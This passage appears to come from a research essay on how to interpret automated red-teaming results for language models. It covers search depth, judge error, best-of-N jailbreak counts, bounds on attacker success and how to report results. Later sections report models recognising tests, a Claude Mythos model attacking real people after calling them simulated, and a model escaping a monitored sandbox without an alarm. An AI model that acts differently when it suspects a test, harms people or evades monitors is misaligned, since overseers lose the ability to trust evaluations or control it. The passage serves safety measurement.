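| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 10.23 |

If differences shrink from one step to the next, a long search does little harm. If they double, ten steps make the prediction useless.

A safety classifier can be worse than any column in this table because inputs with almost the same score can fall on opposite sides of its threshold, and no finite K bounds the resulting jump in output. The Hε bound for substitutes still applies because it depends on how often responses differ rather than by how much.

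Search also tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose ten inputs each have a 20% chance of success, and the model overestimates or underestimates each one by 10 percentage points with equal probability. The model will almost certainly rate at least one input at 30%, and the search will choose it. A deeper search compares more plans, so it has more chances to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong. In poker the rules are known exactly, so this doesn't happen inside the search tree, although a value network's errors at the frontier can have the same effect.

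One remedy is to look fewer steps ahead where the model is unreliable. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors and gives less weight to long predictions from states where those errors are large. Another remedy is to train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree, though this wouldn't reveal a safeguard missing from all of them.

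The multi-step model in the other 2019 paper predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once, so it doesn't need to feed its predictions back in. A tester could try to learn how each three-message sequence ends, but with ten kinds of message there are 1,000 such sequences.

LAMIR's tests give some direct evidence that looking further ahead in a learned game can hurt. When Kubíček and Lisý had the program build the whole game tree from its networks, its strategy was sometimes more exploitable than when it searched a single turn at a time. This happened mainly in Oshi-Zumo, when the grouping was poor and the value network was more accurate than the rest of the model. A tester with a rough substitute for the target might also do better with a short search and a good estimate of what follows, but it would need results from the real target to learn that estimate.

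## What a search result measures

A red-teaming search ends when it finds an input that seemed to work or uses up its budget. To see what a tester can conclude from either outcome, let W be the highest success rate that any attacker could reach with the same access, budget and moves. W corresponds to what a best response would win from an opponent in poker. Such an attacker could use the tester's plan, so that plan's success rate can't exceed W.

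### Lower and upper bounds

A success therefore gives a lower bound on the target's weakness, but only if it is reproducible. Language models' replies vary by chance, and one success may come from an input that works one time in 200. Suppose the tester reruns the successful input ten times and it works nine times. With 95% confidence, the input's true success rate is at least 61%, so W is also at least 61%. The original success shouldn't count towards the nine, because the tester chose this input for having succeeded.

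*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) builds a check like this into its search. It samples five replies to each input and accepts the input only if a judge marks all five as unsafe. An input that works half the time has a 3% chance of passing, and one that works 90% of the time has a 59% chance.

A tester can conclude much less from failed attempts than from successful ones. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds on less than 0.3% of its attempts. But at a rate just below 0.3%, the attacker would still have about a 95% chance of at least one success in its next 1,000 attempts. A different attacker might also send a kind of input that this one never produces. To put an upper bound on W, the tester needs evidence that the search came within some δ of the success rate of a best response. If the search reached a success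 rate of v, then W is at most v + δ. If δ is unknown, W could have any value even when v = 0.

In a small game, a program can compute the exact best response and measure δ. Timbers and colleagues did this for their learned best response in Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice. The opponents were a player who acts at random and a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The table adds up the winnings from both seats:

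| Game | Opponent | Learned best response | Exact best response | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained network | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc hold'em | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc hold'em | Trained network | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |

The trained network was slightly more exploitable than random play in both games. Matches against a strong player would have understated how exploitable it was. In Leduc hold'em, a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips per game from it, while the learned best response won an average of 2.23.

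These shares don't carry over to larger games. In no-limit hold'em, the same method found only 69% of the possible winnings against the opponent who always calls. Timbers and colleagues call the exact calculation barely feasible in limit hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and intractable in no-limit hold'em.

No such calculation exists for a language model. A developer could plant known weaknesses in a test version of the model and count how many the search finds, but the planted weaknesses may be easier to find than ones the developer didn't think of.

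Even an exact value of W would not measure how hard the win is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the win. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has used a similar measure for safeguards. According to a December 2025 government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system it tested was still vulnerable, so a pass-or-fail result would have missed this improvement.

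### Judge error under search

A search can find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

Suppose a search makes 1,000 attempts, all of them fail, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes. About 10 attempts will appear to succeed. The chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000, so a search that keeps its highest-scoring attempt will almost certainly return a failure that the judge marked as a success.

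Now add one attempt that really succeeds, and let the judge recognise real successes 90% of the time. The tester can send the apparent winners to a second judge with the same error rates:

| Stage | Real successes kept | False successes kept | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| Second judge, with independent errors | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Second judge, repeating half of the first judge's false successes | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |

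Re-judging is cheap because only about 11 attempts need it, but the second judge has to make different mistakes from the first.

A language model used as a judge may not reliably identify harmful replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge could barely distinguish harmful from harmless replies by an 8-billion-parameter model. Depending on the attack, the chance that it scored a harmful reply above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, where random scoring would give 50%.

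Those figures probably overstate how often judges err in general, because the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But a search also discards plain refusals, so the sample resembles the replies a tester has left at the end of one.

The study also found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks refined their inputs. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its apparent successes that were real, and the attack with the highest reported rate then had the lowest. That attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the reply its judge rates most harmful. The study recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 20% of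 apparent successes are real and the errors are independent, collecting ten gives an 89% chance that at least one is real.

*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimised inputs raised one small model's average danger score from 0.09 to 0.79. The optimiser was maximising a model judge's score, so judge error may account for part of the rise.

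A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected reported success rate as

tα + f(1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures it marks as successes. Solving for α gives

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

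The correction is very sensitive to errors in f when real successes are rare. With t = 0.9 and a reported rate of 1.09%, α is 0.1% if f is 1%, but 0.66% if f is 0.5%. The tester would have to know f to within a fraction of a percentage point.

The judge's error rates can also differ between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. A developer comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the first was safer.

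### The number of attempts behind a score

An input that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper had compared a method that kept the best of 392 replies to each request with one that used a single reply. The reported success rates were 89% and 31% respectively, but they measured different things.

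Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone could go by sending unaltered requests to an older open-weight model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, their judge marked at least one reply as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repetition may explain much of the success that seemed to come from clever searching.

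*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about multi-turn attacks. When five methods were given the same limits on turns, retries and calls to the target, their ranking changed substantially. Repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could rival methods that kept inventing new ones.

To show that looking ahead helps, a tester has to run the same attacker without look-ahead and give it an equal number of attempts, much as Modicum's designers also played their blueprint without search. If look-ahead uses a substitute model, calls to that model take additional computation, which the attacker without look-ahead could have used to generate and screen more inputs.

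### Frontier values from another target

A tester with few attempts on the real target may have to learn frontier values elsewhere, and those values can mislead the search. In the two-classifier example, the values learned on classifier A are 0.1 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, which are exactly right for A. A search that used them against classifier B would choose *b* and succeed 20% of the time, although *a* would succeed 50% of the time. With two attempts, it would choose *b* twice and succeed 36% of the time, although choosing *a* twice would succeed 75% of the time.

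The error bounds for depth-limited search don't rule this out, because they depend on the value function's error on the current target, which here is 0 on A and 0.4 on B. Local best response has a similar weakness, since its assumption that betting will stop fits some opponents much better than others.

Milec and colleagues note that a value function trained for one particular opponent would improve their search. They consider training one impractical because it takes a lot of computation, and impossible when the program updates its opponent model after every step. An outside tester would have the same difficulty each time the operator retrained a classifier.

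Some evidence supports transfer. Hu and colleagues found that inputs that succeeded on a smaller substitute model usually worked on the intended target too. But those inputs had all passed the five-reply check. A value function also has to rank inputs and conversations that haven't succeeded yet, and their order may differ between targets.

Judge error adds to the problem if the values come from a judge's scores. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly assessed 45% of one model's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of another's. A value function trained on its scores for the first model would learn the judge's mistakes along with the model's weaknesses.

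A success confirmed on the real target still counts even if the frontier values were poor, because the input worked. But poor frontier values weaken the evidence from a failed search, because the search may have used its budget on the wrong inputs.

### Targets that recognise tests

A language model may detect cues about whether it is in a test or in real use, and the tester can't see how the model has classified the setting. This is private information, like a hidden card. The model must follow the same strategy in both settings unless it can tell them apart, in which case its strategy in a test places no limit on its strategy in real use. This can happen even with a fixed model that doesn't adapt to the tester, because it can still respond differently to different cues.

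In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening. In one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

That figure measures how often the model considered the question, not how well it can tell tests from real use. As an invented example, suppose a target misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and 20% of those it takes for real use. If it correctly identifies 96% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1.8% of their conversations. The rate in real use would be 2.9% if the target mistook 90% of real conversations for tests, but 19% if it mistook only 5% of them. Testers therefore need to know how often the target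 mistakes real use for a test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's ability and tendency to distinguish evaluation from deployment. Neither establishes how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect in its results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, a judge using readouts of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

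A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its victims were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

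Good behaviour is harder to interpret. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

### What to report

These details let a reader work out which bound a red-teaming result supports:

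| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Access | The version of the target, what the tester could see, whether it could reset the target, and any substitute it used |
| Budget | Attempts, turns and retries for each goal, calls to any substitute, and how many attempts each reported success had behind it |
| Moves allowed | The kinds of input the search could choose, how it grouped them, and whether it could rewind |
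| Assumed defender | Whether the model of the defender was fixed or adaptive, whether the operator changed anything during the test, and any signs that the target recognised it |
| Judge error | False-positive and false-negative rates for this target and this search, and how many apparent successes survived independent re-judging |
| Search without look-ahead | The result from the same moves, judge and budget |

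The report should also say what counts as an attempt. In a UK AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused in 64% of all runs, and when those are counted, the rate falls to about 16%. The 45% figure is more useful for judging the monitor, and the 16% figure for judging the model and monitor together.

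The definition of success matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activity that an earlier study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety, even with a perfect judge.

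Researchers can report a count as a bound when error rates remain uncertain. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI says it refined a monitor for cheating to reduce false positives, then estimated how many known examples the monitor missed. It presents the counts as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may have missed others.

Some red-teaming exercises need less than this. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement from red-teaming as an "existence proof", which aims to show that a fault exists. For that, a developer needs one input, the target's reply, and confirmation that the reply is harmful and reproducible.
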